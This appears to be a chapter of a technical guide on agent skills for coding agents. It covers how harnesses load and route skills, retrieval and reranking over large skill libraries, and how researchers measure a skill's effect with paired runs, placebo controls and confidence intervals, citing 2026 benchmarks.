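Always-loaded instructions make most sense for rules that apply to every task. In an experiment in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers put all their skills into the system prompt for this reason. The skills contained only rules for behaviour, with no scripts or reference files to open later. Vercel still recommends skills for specific jobs that a user deliberately starts, such as upgrading a project to a new version of Next.js. By the same logic,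 the research office might put its date format in AGENTS.md and keep its survey-cleaning instructions in a skill.

### Calling a skill by name

When a user starts a message in Claude Code with `/clean-survey-data`, the harness finds the skill and inserts its instructions, so the model doesn't choose whether to load it. This works only at the start of a message. If the name appears in the middle of a sentence, the model has permission to run the skill but judges from the wording whether the user wanted that.

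If the author has set `disable-model-invocation`, only a person can start the skill. Claude Code then leaves the skill's description out of the context, so it uses no tokens until someone calls it. *@skills* (2026) argues for calling most skills by name, saying that the only benefit of keeping a skill permanently in the prompt is automatic triggering, and that an agent can reliably handle well under a hundred skills that way. The drawback is that people have to know which skills exist, and the colleague who asked to have the responses sorted out may never have heard of `clean-survey-data`.

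### Running a skill in a separate agent

Some harnesses can run a skill in a sub-agent, a second agent session with its own context. In Claude Code, the skill's author enables this by adding `context: fork` to the frontmatter. The sub-agent receives the skill's instructions as its task and returns a summary. Script output and intermediate results stay out of the main conversation, which is useful if the skill involves a lot of reading.

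The sub-agent has no access to the earlier conversation. If the colleague had already told the main agent to ignore responses from the pilot survey, a sub-agent cleaning the data wouldn't have that instruction. The skill must also contain a task. Anthropic warns that a sub-agent given only guidelines, such as naming conventions, will return nothing useful. These sub-agents normally run in the background with a narrower set of tools, so a skill that works in the main conversation can fail in a sub-agent because a tool it needs is missing.

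### How often agents open suitable skills

The harness can change the results even when the model and skills stay the same. For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested three models both in their developer's harness and in OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with models from many companies.

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Trials in which the agent opened a supplied skill |
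|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 92.0% |

Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 performed almost equally well in both harnesses. With skills, it scored eight points higher in Claude Code, even though it opened them less often there. Most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps how the harness presents the instructions or handles the work that follows.

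In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in only 54% of trials and passed 68.7% of those. The published counts imply that it passed about 34% of the rest, almost exactly its pass rate without skills. Failing to open skills may well have lowered its pass rate, but it may also have opened them mainly on tasks where they were most useful.

Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, agents opened a supplied skill in 46.4% to 99.2% of trials, and roughly two thirds of all failed trials came after the agent had opened one. The remaining third, in which the agent opened no skill, is still substantial. Each task came with a small set of suitable skills drawn from the top quarter for quality, which the researchers call an optimistic scenario.

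A test with a larger set of skills, less closely matched to the tasks, gave a different result. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding flaws in blockchain programs. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened skills in all 40 audits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same harness and skills, opened none, and almost none in other harnesses. The study identifies triggering as a primary bottleneck and attributes it mainly to the model. But in SkillsBench the same DeepSeek model, running in OpenHands, opened a skill in 69.3% of trials. The model alone can't explain that difference. The number of skills, their fit to the task and the kind of work are all plausible reasons.

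A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation studying how to deliver skills over MCP also found in early experiments that models often ignored the available skills. The models tried the tools directly and sometimes failed before they found the skill that explained those tools.

Lee and colleagues plan to separate some of these causes in 20,400 trials with four harnesses and two models. The factors they will vary, one at a time, include the detail in names and descriptions, the strength of any instruction to use skills, and the number of skills available, from 1 to 140. Their paper has no results yet because it is a registered report, which sets out the method before data collection.

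## Choosing from a large library

A harness can show the model every description in a library of fifty skills. But the descriptions of 16,000 skills, at about 100 tokens each, would take 1.6 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. Harnesses set their limits far below the full window. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex allows skill descriptions 2% of the window, so a million-token window has room for about 200 of them. With a larger library, a program has to search for candidates before the model can choose.

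Agents start missing skills they need long before the context window is full. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, kept the right skills installed, and added others chosen without regard to the task. Agents built on three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) opened 73.6% of the skills they needed when nothing was added, but only 27.4% when 1,000 skills were added. In about half the runs with the added skills, they opened none. Yet when choosing skills was their only task, the same models picked out 73.9% of the right ones from the full list. The descriptions were evidently clear enough, and the difficulty came from choosing skills while also reading files and planning commands. In a smaller test on ten tasks, the researchers blanked out the text of the added entries but kept the list about as long, and loading largely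 recovered. Competing descriptions therefore seem to interfere with loading more than the length of the list does.

Shortlisting skills helps agents solve more tasks with fewer tokens. With 1,000 skills added, agents solved 38.6% of the tasks in at least one of three runs. When a model first cut the list to five skills or fewer, they solved 51.6%, and the average run used about 550,000 tokens instead of nearly 2 million. However, an agent can't load a skill left off the shortlist if it discovers partway through a task that it needs it.

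### How the search works

Suppose the research office wants timestamped transcripts of some interviews it has recorded, and the recordings must stay on its own computers. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two skills that could match this request. `speech-to-text` transcribes audio and video locally and returns text with timestamps, while `audio-transcriber` sends uploaded audio files to a cloud service.

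The first stage usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The search program computes a vector for every skill in advance. When the request arrives, it computes one more and ranks the skills by cosine similarity,

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖),

where q is the request's vector and s the skill's. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Both transcription skills would probably score well, because the request and both descriptions are about turning recordings into text. The condition about where the recordings may go is a small part of what each vector has to summarise.

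Keyword search can replace this stage or work alongside it. The standard formula, BM25, scores a skill by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. It works well for product names but poorly when the request and the skill use different words for the same thing. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) found that the two kinds of search return different useful candidates, so combining them often helps.

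In the second stage, a reranker reads the request together with one candidate and scores the pair. It can connect "must stay on our computers" with "cloud service" and move `audio-transcriber` down the list. According to *Skill Is Not Document* (2026), the embedding model searches the whole library efficiently, and the reranker chooses between closely matched candidates. Rerankers are too slow to search the whole library themselves. In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) measured 21 milliseconds to embed a request and 831 milliseconds to rerank 20 skills with a model of the same size. At that rate, reranking 16,000 skills would take about 11 minutes per request.

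The agent or a separate language model makes the final choice, reading the few remaining candidates and picking one or two. It should also be able to pick none. For example, the search tool in *SkillBrowser* (2026) returns nothing if no skill meets a firm requirement in the request.

A search program can read a skill's whole body as well as its description. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of this on 75 requests and about 80,000 skills. Their strongest pipeline of general-purpose models put a needed skill first for 68% of requests when it searched the full text, and for 24% when it searched only names and descriptions. The median description in that collection has 21 words and the median body has 704, so an agent that chooses by description hasn't seen much of the text that distinguishes one skill from another. Kang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from full text, between 1.5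 and 11.4 points on a different measure. A model wrote their test requests from names and descriptions alone, which probably made the requests match the descriptions unusually well.

Chen and colleagues' system finds skills using the agent model itself rather than separate search models. It records the model's internal activity as the model reads each skill at installation, then compares this with the model's activity on the task. In 372 simulated sessions where the need for a skill arose partway through, the system beat the best conventional pipeline by 8.6 to 21.9 points, depending on the scenario. It requires access to the model's internals, so teams that use a model only through a company's API can't adopt it.

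### How researchers score a search

The usual measures differ in how they treat requests that need several skills. Suppose a request needs two skills. Search A ranks them first and fourth, while search B ranks one first and leaves the other out of the top ten.

| Measure | What it records | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | Whether a needed skill comes first | 1 | 1 |
| Recall@10 | Share of the needed skills in the top ten | 1 | 0.5 |
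| Completeness@10 | Whether all the needed skills are in the top ten | 1 | 0 |
| NDCG@10 | How near the top the needed skills are | 0.88 | 0.61 |

NDCG stands for "normalised discounted cumulative gain". A needed skill at position i scores 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. Search A scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The highest possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, with the two needed skills in first and second place, so Search A's NDCG is 0.88. Researchers average each measure over all requests and usually multiply by 100.

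### SkillRet and the trouble with long requests

SkillRet tests skill search separately from whether the agent then completes the task. Kang and colleagues narrowed 22,795 public skills to 16,129 and split these into two sets. The training set for search models has 10,123 skills and 63,259 sample requests, and the evaluation library has 6,006 skills and 4,392 requests.

For each request, a language model received the names and descriptions of one to three randomly drawn skills, along with some real questions as examples of style. It had to write a message that needed all the skills without naming any, and could decline if the combination made no sense. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the evaluation requests and a Qwen model wrote the training requests, so that a search model couldn't benefit from learning one model's writing style. The researchers discarded requests that echoed the skill's text too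 closely. A second model then reviewed the rest for relevance, realism and whether the task needed the skill, and three human experts made the final check. The team also merged evaluation skills that did the same job in different words, since otherwise a search that found an equally good skill would count as wrong.

| Search method | NDCG@10 | Completeness@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 51.7 | 44.6 |
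| Best general-purpose embedding model | 70.3 | 61.6 |
| SkillRouter's embedding model | 73.5 | 62.7 |
| Small embedding model fine-tuned on SkillRet | 81.1 | 78.9 |
| Large embedding model fine-tuned on SkillRet | 86.4 | 88.1 |

Training on skills mattered more than model size. A model with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that was trained on skills scored 64.6, while a general-purpose model with 12 billion scored 59.0. Requests that needed three skills were the hardest. The small model found all three skills for 1.8% of these requests before fine-tuning and 42.1% afterwards.

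The evaluation requests have a median length of 170 words, and most of those words don't help identify the right skill. For example, a long message about the staff survey, the board meeting and who will read the results might have only one relevant sentence, which mentions that some people answered twice. To test whether models rely on such sentences, Kang and colleagues masked the most influential sentence in each single-skill request and searched again. The small model's NDCG@10 fell from 73.4 to 56.3 before fine-tuning and from 80.9 to 57.3 after it, so masking one sentence reduced the gain from fine-tuning from 7.5 points to 1.0. This fits the researchers' explanation that training makes a model focus more on the few sentences that signal a skill.

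Some of the improvement may be specific to the way SkillRet creates its requests. Fine-tuning raised the small model's Recall@10 by about 20 points on SkillRet, from 67.9 to 87.7. *Imagine Before Acting* tested both versions on a different set of tasks, adding its own method to each, and the fine-tuned model led by only about 5 points, 74.7 to 69.5. The gap may be smaller partly because that method makes up for some of what the untuned model lacks. Real requests can also be as terse as "sort out the responses", which gives a search model very little information.

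In Kang and colleagues' one end-to-end test, better skill search left the pass rate almost unchanged. On 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.5% of attempts without skills and 65.8% with skills found by the small fine-tuned model. The average cost per attempt fell from 86 to 78 cents.

### Cleaning up the library

Search can also improve if the library contains less junk. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCorpus*, gathered about 821,000 SKILL.md files from 62 sources and reduced them to 96,401 skills. They first selected sources and dropped duplicate repositories, then put the rest through six stages:

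1. Reject files that don't parse as valid skills.
2. Reject files with an unsuitable length or form.
3. Remove duplicates, which cut the collection from 283,844 skills to 101,111. Most were exact copies, and a language model judged the borderline cases.
4. Have a language model score each skill for usefulness, robustness and safety.
5. Remove 915 skills that looked unsafe, some of them possibly malicious, and 3,795 without a suitable open licence.
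6. Add the quality adjustments, vectors and index entries that the search needs.

A low quality score excluded a skill only if it was on a safety check, and the combined score didn't predict whether a skill would help with a task. Far more skills were removed as duplicates than for bad writing.

Wang and colleagues paired the collection with an embedding model, a reranker and a language model that reads the full text of the top candidates and selects at most two. They tested this with two Qwen models in two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Raven. Scores rose by an average of 7.5 points on SkillsBench, 2.8 on QwenClawBench (100 agent tasks modelled on real use) and 1.5 on GDPVal (220 pieces of professional work, such as legal and financial documents). Each gain is at least three times its standard error, so the collection helped, though only modestly outside SkillsBench.

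The strongest pairing, the larger Qwen model in Raven, rose from 9.2% to 22.6% on SkillsBench with the fine-tuned search models and the cleaned collection. It reached 13.8% when general-purpose search models replaced the fine-tuned ones, and 14.9% when the 821,000 raw files replaced the cleaned collection. Both the fine-tuning and the cleaning seem to matter, although these two lower scores come from single runs and differ by only one task.

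The SkillsBench result should be treated with some caution because the benchmark's skills are public, so the collection may contain copies of them. Wang and colleagues did not give the agent the benchmark's own skills, which they had added for a separate search test, but they also did not audit the public files for material written for the benchmark's tasks. In one of the successes they describe, a skill called `manufacturing-failure-reason-codebook-normalization` enabled the agent to complete a task called `manufacturing-codebook-normalization`. The two other benchmarks show smaller gains, which Wang and colleagues attribute to higher starting scores.

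### When agents must find their own skills

Most tests of skills give the agent a few skills that suit the task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed this help in steps. To show how much it can help, they cite a SkillsBench task about finding the days on which rivers flooded. The three curated skills for that task include the service to call for water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

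The researchers collected 34,198 openly licensed skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under six conditions.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, which the agent may open or ignore | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with similar ones, five in total | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a library that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
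| Agent searches a library without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over working without skills shrank from 20 points to 3, and it lost 12 of those 17 points before it had to search for anything. It opened every curated skill in 49% of runs when it had only those, and in 31% when similar ones were mixed in. The third model, Kimi K2.5, had a pass rate of 38.9% with curated skills and still 33.5% when it had to search for them. Its rate fell to 19.8% once they were removed from the library, slightly below its 21.8% without skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but gaps of one or two points on 84 tasks are small, and Qwen's score rose by two points when distractors were added.

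In the search conditions, the agent wrote its own queries, read the results and tried again. Claude's top five included 65.5% of the curated skills with this method, compared with 47.0% for a single embedding search on the task's text. Its best tool merged keyword and embedding results by giving each skill 0.5/(60 + r) points from each list, where r is the skill's position. This favors skills that rank well on both lists. For example, a skill in third place on both gets 0.0159 points and ranks above one that is first on one list and tenth on the other, which gets 0.0153.

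### Adapting what the search returns

A skill from a public library rarely fits the job exactly, so Liu, Ji and colleagues also tested two ways of rewriting skills after retrieval. In general refinement, an agent improves each skill separately, without seeing the task, by inventing test requests and comparing results with and without the skill. In task-specific refinement, the agent reads the task and all the retrieved skills, attempts a solution, and judges the result itself because it has no access to the verifier. It then writes new skills that keep what worked, drop what misled it and add what it had to work out. A fresh attempt at the task starts with these new skills.

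One task required the agent to spread a neural network's calculations across several processors. Without refinement, it retrieved two useful skills, opened only one, and wrote a program that failed when run on more than one processor. With refinement, it combined the splitting method from the first skill with the technique for custom gradient functions from the second, and the new program passed every test.

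The table shows pass rates with retrieved skills before and after task-specific refinement.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the library | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

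Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and no curated skills, which makes it the fairer test of a public library. Claude passed 57.7% without skills, so retrieval added 3.7 points and refinement another 4.1. General refinement took it only to 63.3%. (The final 65.5% happens to equal the score that Kang and colleagues measured for the same model with no skills at all, on 80 tasks in their own set-up, so only the differences within each study mean much.)

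Task-specific refinement gives the agent a practice attempt, and no condition tested practice without retrieved skills, so some of the improvement could come from the practice. Practice can't explain all of it, because Claude had the same practice on SkillsBench after the curated skills were removed and did no better. Liu, Ji and colleagues had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the retrieved skills covered each task. Claude's skills averaged about 4.0 in the two settings where refinement helped it and 3.5 in the one where it didn't. They conclude that refinement makes good retrieved skills more useful but can't supply what they lack. Kimi is an exception, since its skills scored 3.8 in the setting where refinement made it worse.

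Refinement is also expensive. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the method with Qwen on the same 34,000 skills and compared it with an ordinary embedding search plus a small reranker. Both scored 44.2%, counting partial credit, compared with 42.0% for plain keyword search and 35.2% without skills. The run with refinement cost $51.30 in total, while the run with embedding search cost about $27.50, almost the same as using no skills. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers used their own version of the method, which did worse than the original in at least one setting. Even so, it is sensible to try a cheap search first.

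### A missed skill or a missing one

An agent may work without a suitable skill because the search missed it or because the library never had one. Better search fixes the first problem, but the second requires somebody to write the skill.

Researchers can measure how much missed skills hurt performance by supplying the right ones directly. Zheng and colleagues did this with four models in Claude Code. The agents passed 14.9% of attempts without skills, 27.6% with the top result from the best search method, and 32.7% with the right skills. The top result therefore provided about 71% of the available gain, and perfect search would have added 5 points. Kang and colleagues tested rankings in a similar way, adding any missing skill to the 20 candidates before reranking. NDCG@10 rose only from 87.7 to 88.9, so their best embedding model had already found nearly all the relevant skills.

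Missing skills are harder to study, because a researcher has to know that no suitable skill exists. Liu, Ji and colleagues created that situation by removing the curated skills, which lowered Kimi's score by 13.7 points, Qwen's by 7.0 and Claude's by 1.7. Claude had less to lose because it had opened a skill in only 44% of runs while the curated ones were still in the library, so its small drop doesn't mean that it had little use for them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also describes a planned comparison between a curated skill and automatic choice from an installed library.

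Wang and colleagues grouped SkillsBench tasks by how highly the reranker scored the best skill it found. The average gain was 2.2 points in the lowest group and 25.1 in the highest. They attribute the small gain in the lowest group to a shortage of good skills in the library, which better matching can't fix. However, the score is also low when the search overlooks a good skill, so it can't fully separate the two causes.

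A library can also contain skills that match a task's topic but don't fit the task, and loading them can be worse than loading none. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to change an exchange rate in an Excel table embedded in a PowerPoint slide. Without skills, it worked through the nested files and passed all eight checks. With two Office skills from the collection, it followed instructions meant for ordinary, separate files, never replaced the embedded table, and failed two checks.

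## How the effect of a skill is measured

The researchers discovered the damage to the embedded table because they had also run the task without skills. If they had run it only with the two Office skills, passing six of eight checks might have looked like a decent result on a difficult file.

### The same task, with and without

Suppose the research office wants to know whether `clean-survey-data` is worth keeping. It takes last year's export, for which it already has a correct clean file, and has the agent clean it twice, once with the skill installed and once without. The request, model, harness, tools and limits on time and tokens are the same both times. A verifier, a program that checks whether the final result is correct, compares each output with the correct file. The office repeats the test several times, because agents don't do the same thing on every run, and then runs it on other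 exports.

A paired experiment measures a skill's effect by comparing the agent's pass rates with and without it. An easy export task raises both rates, so its easiness largely cancels out in the difference between them. Both runs also have the same time limit, so if a skill prescribes a method so slow that the agent runs out of time, as happened in the exam-scheduling task, the failure should count against the skill.

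For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempt each of 87 tasks three times with skills and three times without. They ran each of the 9,396 attempts in a fresh copy of the task's environment. They averaged the attempts at each task, then averaged over tasks, so that every task counts equally.

The skill gain is the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it, in percentage points. The normalized gain divides this by the room for improvement that was left without the skill:

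g = (with − without) / (1 − without).

Li and colleagues took the formula from physics teaching, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare the test results of about six thousand students. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8% of SkillsBench without skills and 66.5% with them, a gain of 19.7 points. Without skills it failed 53.2% of the time, so g, the share of those failures that the skills removed, is 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%.

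The same value of g can describe quite different situations. The first two rows below are SkillsBench results in the OpenHands harness, and the third is invented.

| Case | Without | With | Skill gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | +13.6 | 20.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 | 20.5% |
| An agent that rarely fails | 90% | 92% | +2 | 20% |

MiniMax gained three more tasks per hundred than Sonnet but still failed almost two thirds of the time with skills. The third agent gained two tasks per hundred, which could easily be luck. The same loss also lowers g more when the starting point is high. A fall from 90% to 80% gives a g of −100%, while a fall from 50% to 40% gives −20%. At a starting point of 100%, g is undefined.

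Neither measure shows how many tasks a skill breaks. A skill that fixes 20 of 100 tasks and breaks none has the same gain as one that fixes 30 and breaks 10, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on those 10. It is best to report both pass rates, both gains and the results for each task.

### A skill that contains the answer

A skill that listed the rows of the correct clean file could get a perfect score on one year's export but would be useless for the next year's. Li and colleagues therefore require skills to cover a class of problems, and contributors must take them from public repositories or earlier professional work. An automated check rejects skills that contain file names from the task, unexplained constants, commands copied from the reference solution, or expected outputs. The task description does not name the skills.

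The risk is greater when a program rewrites skills after seeing failed attempts, since the answer can slip into the new version. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a method of this kind and a manual check of whether sampled revisions were reusable guidance or solutions to single tasks. The paper distinguishes this leakage from training-data contamination, in which the model already saw the task in training. Contamination can raise the pass rates both with and without the skill, which leaves less room for the skill to help, and pairing can't correct for that.

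A skill can also contain the rules used to grade the task. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of SkillsBench's source code, criticises the benchmark for enforcing grading rules that the task prompt omits. If a skill mentions such a rule, the agent with the skill meets a requirement that the other agent was never given. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to concentrate on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". This is sensible advice for an office whose checks reflect real needs, but in a benchmark it makes expertise harder to distinguish from knowledge of the grading rules. The remedy is to compare the verifier with the prompt line by line, which few people seem to do.

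### Tasks that suit the skill

The choice of test tasks can exaggerate a skill's benefit. For example, a skill for merging duplicate respondents will look excellent if every test file is full of duplicates. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by having contributors write skills independently of the tasks. They also rejected, however, candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. This is reasonable for comparing agents, because such tasks reveal little, but it probably makes the average gain larger than it would be in ordinary work.

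The best control is to choose the tasks before anyone knows whether skills help with them, preferably for some other purpose. Terminal-Bench comes close to this, and skills from a public library gave a much smaller gain on it.

### Useful text or just more text

Installing a skill adds text to the context as well as expertise. Any orderly instructions might make a model work more carefully, or a long page might distract it. To control for these effects, a third set of runs gives the agent placebo instructions of the same length and format on an irrelevant topic. The experimenter has to put them into the context because the agent probably wouldn't open them on its own.

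SkillsBench does not compare skills with a placebo, meaning irrelevant text of the same length, and Li and colleagues list this control as future work. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) is one of the few studies to use it. Agents passed 68.3% of data-science tasks without a skill, 67.5% with skills written by a language model, and 66.9% with a placebo about office supplies. They scored 0.6 percentage points higher with the real skills than with the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from −2.2 to +3.4. Neither the skills nor the extra text measurably changed the pass rate.

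*SkillCenter* (2026) describes a test that used three irrelevant skills as a placebo. Skills found by keyword search never did better than the placebo. In a separate set of tasks, the necessary conventions were written down only in one skill, and supplying that skill helped decisively where the agent lacked the knowledge. The placebo comparison can therefore distinguish a useful skill from one that is merely related to the task.

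A stricter test replaces good content with bad. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one faulty. Another model then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Its success rate was 23% without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the faulty ones. Most of the benefit must come from the content, since the faulty skills also added text. The researchers had only overall success rates and couldn't estimate the uncertainty, so the drop from 23% to 20% may be due to chance.

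It is hard to change a skill's form without changing its content. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an attempt with 88 SkillsBench documents, each rewritten in four styles, from abstract principles to checklists. Audits checked that the rewrites kept the essential content and added nothing unsupported. But the rewrites differ in length, which could explain part of any difference in effect between styles.

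### Memory, chance and judges

Many harnesses keep notes between sessions. If the agent notes during its first attempt at the survey that 99 can be an age, its second attempt may succeed without the skill, and the office will underrate the skill. Starting every run in a new session and working folder doesn't prevent this if the harness stores its notes elsewhere, so the experimenter also has to switch off that memory or keep it separate for each run.

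Chance alone can make a skill appear to help. If an agent passes half its attempts with or without a skill, three runs with the skill will produce more passes than three runs without it about 34% of the time. Larger experiments can be inconclusive too. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), a security study of 180 runs, found a gain of 8.9 points with an interval from −6.8 to +24.6. When pass rates are near 50%, narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 770 independent runs in each condition, although pairing runs can reduce that number.

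The measured gain from a skill depends on which tasks were sampled, and repeating the same few tasks doesn't remove that uncertainty. To estimate it, researchers often use a bootstrap over tasks. They draw tasks at random from the set, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, then recalculate the gain. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

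People tend to focus on the tasks with the most extreme results after seeing the data. Extreme results usually include some luck, so a second measurement tends to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* applies this to the SkillsBench tasks on which skills seemed to hurt performance. The largest drop on any task was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, and chance can easily produce a gap of that size. Rerunning these tasks would show whether the skills really hurt performance.

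Many outputs, such as reports and slide decks, are hard to check with a program, so researchers use a language model to grade them. The model may give higher scores to a certain style or to work that resembles the skill. Known ways to limit this bias are using a program where possible, hiding from the judge which run had the skill, comparing several judges, and having people grade a sample. Studies of skills rarely do all of this, and often use a single judge model with some manual spot checks.

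### Making tests for one skill

A fixed benchmark is of limited use for testing a new skill because it may contain no tasks relevant to that skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) use a model to generate realistic tasks from a skill. Other models prepare the files, write the grading criteria and discard tasks that don't run or that give away the criteria. SkillAudit, the system in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), also generates its tasks from the skill.

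*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills), a system developed at the chip company NVIDIA that relies more on the skill's author. The author keeps test requests beside the skill, as programmers keep tests beside their code, and can have a model draft the first few. Each request comes with a reference answer and a list of things the agent should be seen to do. ACES suggests four kinds of request: one that names the skill, one that only describes the job, one surrounded by other details, and one that shouldn't trigger the skill.

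| Framework | Source of the tasks | Grading | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues | A model reads the skill | One model judge | About 500 skills, 1,000 tasks, 19 combinations of model and harness |
| SkillAudit | A model reads the skill | Automated checks and one model judge | 226 skills, 3 tasks each, 6 combinations |
| ACES | The author, with optional help from a model | Fixed rules and model judges | 58 skills with complete results, 947 paired cases, 4 harnesses |

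A generated task can give away the procedure that the skill is supposed to teach. If the task tells the agent to blank out every 99 except in the age column, the skill has nothing left to add. SkillAudit therefore shows the agent only the business goal, such as preparing the responses for analysis, and reserves the analysis of the skill, the checklist and the expected outcome for the grader. This fixes that bias, but the results are still biased because the system deliberately aims its tasks at things the skill offers and the model is thought to lack. They therefore estimate how much the skill helps on jobs it was made for.

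### Usefulness or obedience?

The framework with 1,000 tasks gives two scores out of 100. Goal completion covers whether the agent produced what the user asked for. Instruction following covers whether it worked the way the skill prescribes, down to libraries, naming rules and forbidden patterns. The overall score in the published results is the average of the two. These are six of the 19 combinations:

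| Model | Instruction following, without → with | Goal completion, without → with | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 89.8 → 97.0 | +22.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 → 85.0 | 90.3 → 97.2 | +20.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 97.5 | +16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 92.0 → 96.5 | +13.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 → 60.1 | 89.3 → 92.0 | +7.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 18.6 → 25.2 | 45.7 → 50.0 | +5.5 |

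Averaged over all 19, instruction following rose by about 25 points and goal completion by about 5.5, so most of the overall gain comes from better instruction following. The agent without the skill never saw the instructions on which the judge marked it, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is "expected by construction".

They argue that many users want obedience, since strong models can already complete most tasks and the open question is whether they do so in the way the user prefers. One of their tasks asks the agent to repair a script written for an outdated Hugging Face command. The agent kept using the old command name without the skill and switched to the new one with it. Following the skill is clearly useful in that case, as it is for the office that wants its cost centre in the "reference" box.

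But the score gives as much credit for following a bad rule as a good one. If the survey skill had wrongly told the agent to blank out every 99, including people's ages, an agent that obeyed would have scored higher on instruction following. The goal completion criteria should penalize this mistake, but a model writes them after reading the same skill and could easily miss it. I would treat the 5.5 points as the better guide to usefulness, and as a low estimate, because most models had so little room to improve.

 

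The set-up has other limits. The researchers told the agent that relevant skills were installed, so the results don't reflect the difficulty of finding them. The total of about 38,000 runs implies one attempt at each of the 1,000 tasks for each of the 19 combinations under each of the two conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every run, including its own, and had the largest overall gain. Its input as judge also included the agents' logs, which probably showed which runs had the skill. This doesn't prove bias, but it would be worth checking the results with a second judge.

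ACES raises the same question in another form. Its Skill Lift is the average difference, with the skill minus without it, over a set M of measures:

Lift = (1/|M|) Σ (score with − score without).

The default evaluation uses six measures, each scored from 0 to 1. Two cover the result, namely accuracy and whether the agent reached the goal. One covers security. The other three cover the process: whether the agent opened the expected skill and ran its script, whether it avoided wasted steps, and whether it behaved as the skill's author specified. Over 947 paired cases, the average score rose from 0.533 without skills to 0.746 with them, a lift of 0.213. The three process measures account for about 70% of that lift, and some of it is automatic because an agent can't open a skill it doesn't have. Kevin and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a lift of 0.180 for the two result measures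 alone, which is the figure to compare with other skill gains.

The researchers handle uncertainty more carefully than most. The 947 cases come from only 58 skills, so they also resampled whole skills, which widened the interval for the lift from 0.197–0.230 to 0.190–0.235. Some runs had no score. In the 898 cases the researchers could reconstruct, the lift was 0.215. It fell to 0.184 when they added the cases in which only the run with the skill lacked a score and counted those runs as failures.

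ACES can also keep other skills installed in both conditions. When testing the survey skill, for example, every run might also include a log-reading skill and a release-planning skill. The agent then has to choose among skills in both conditions, so the difference in results reflects what the survey skill adds. This partly substitutes for a placebo, but nothing ensures that the agent reads the other skills or that they are as long as the survey skill.

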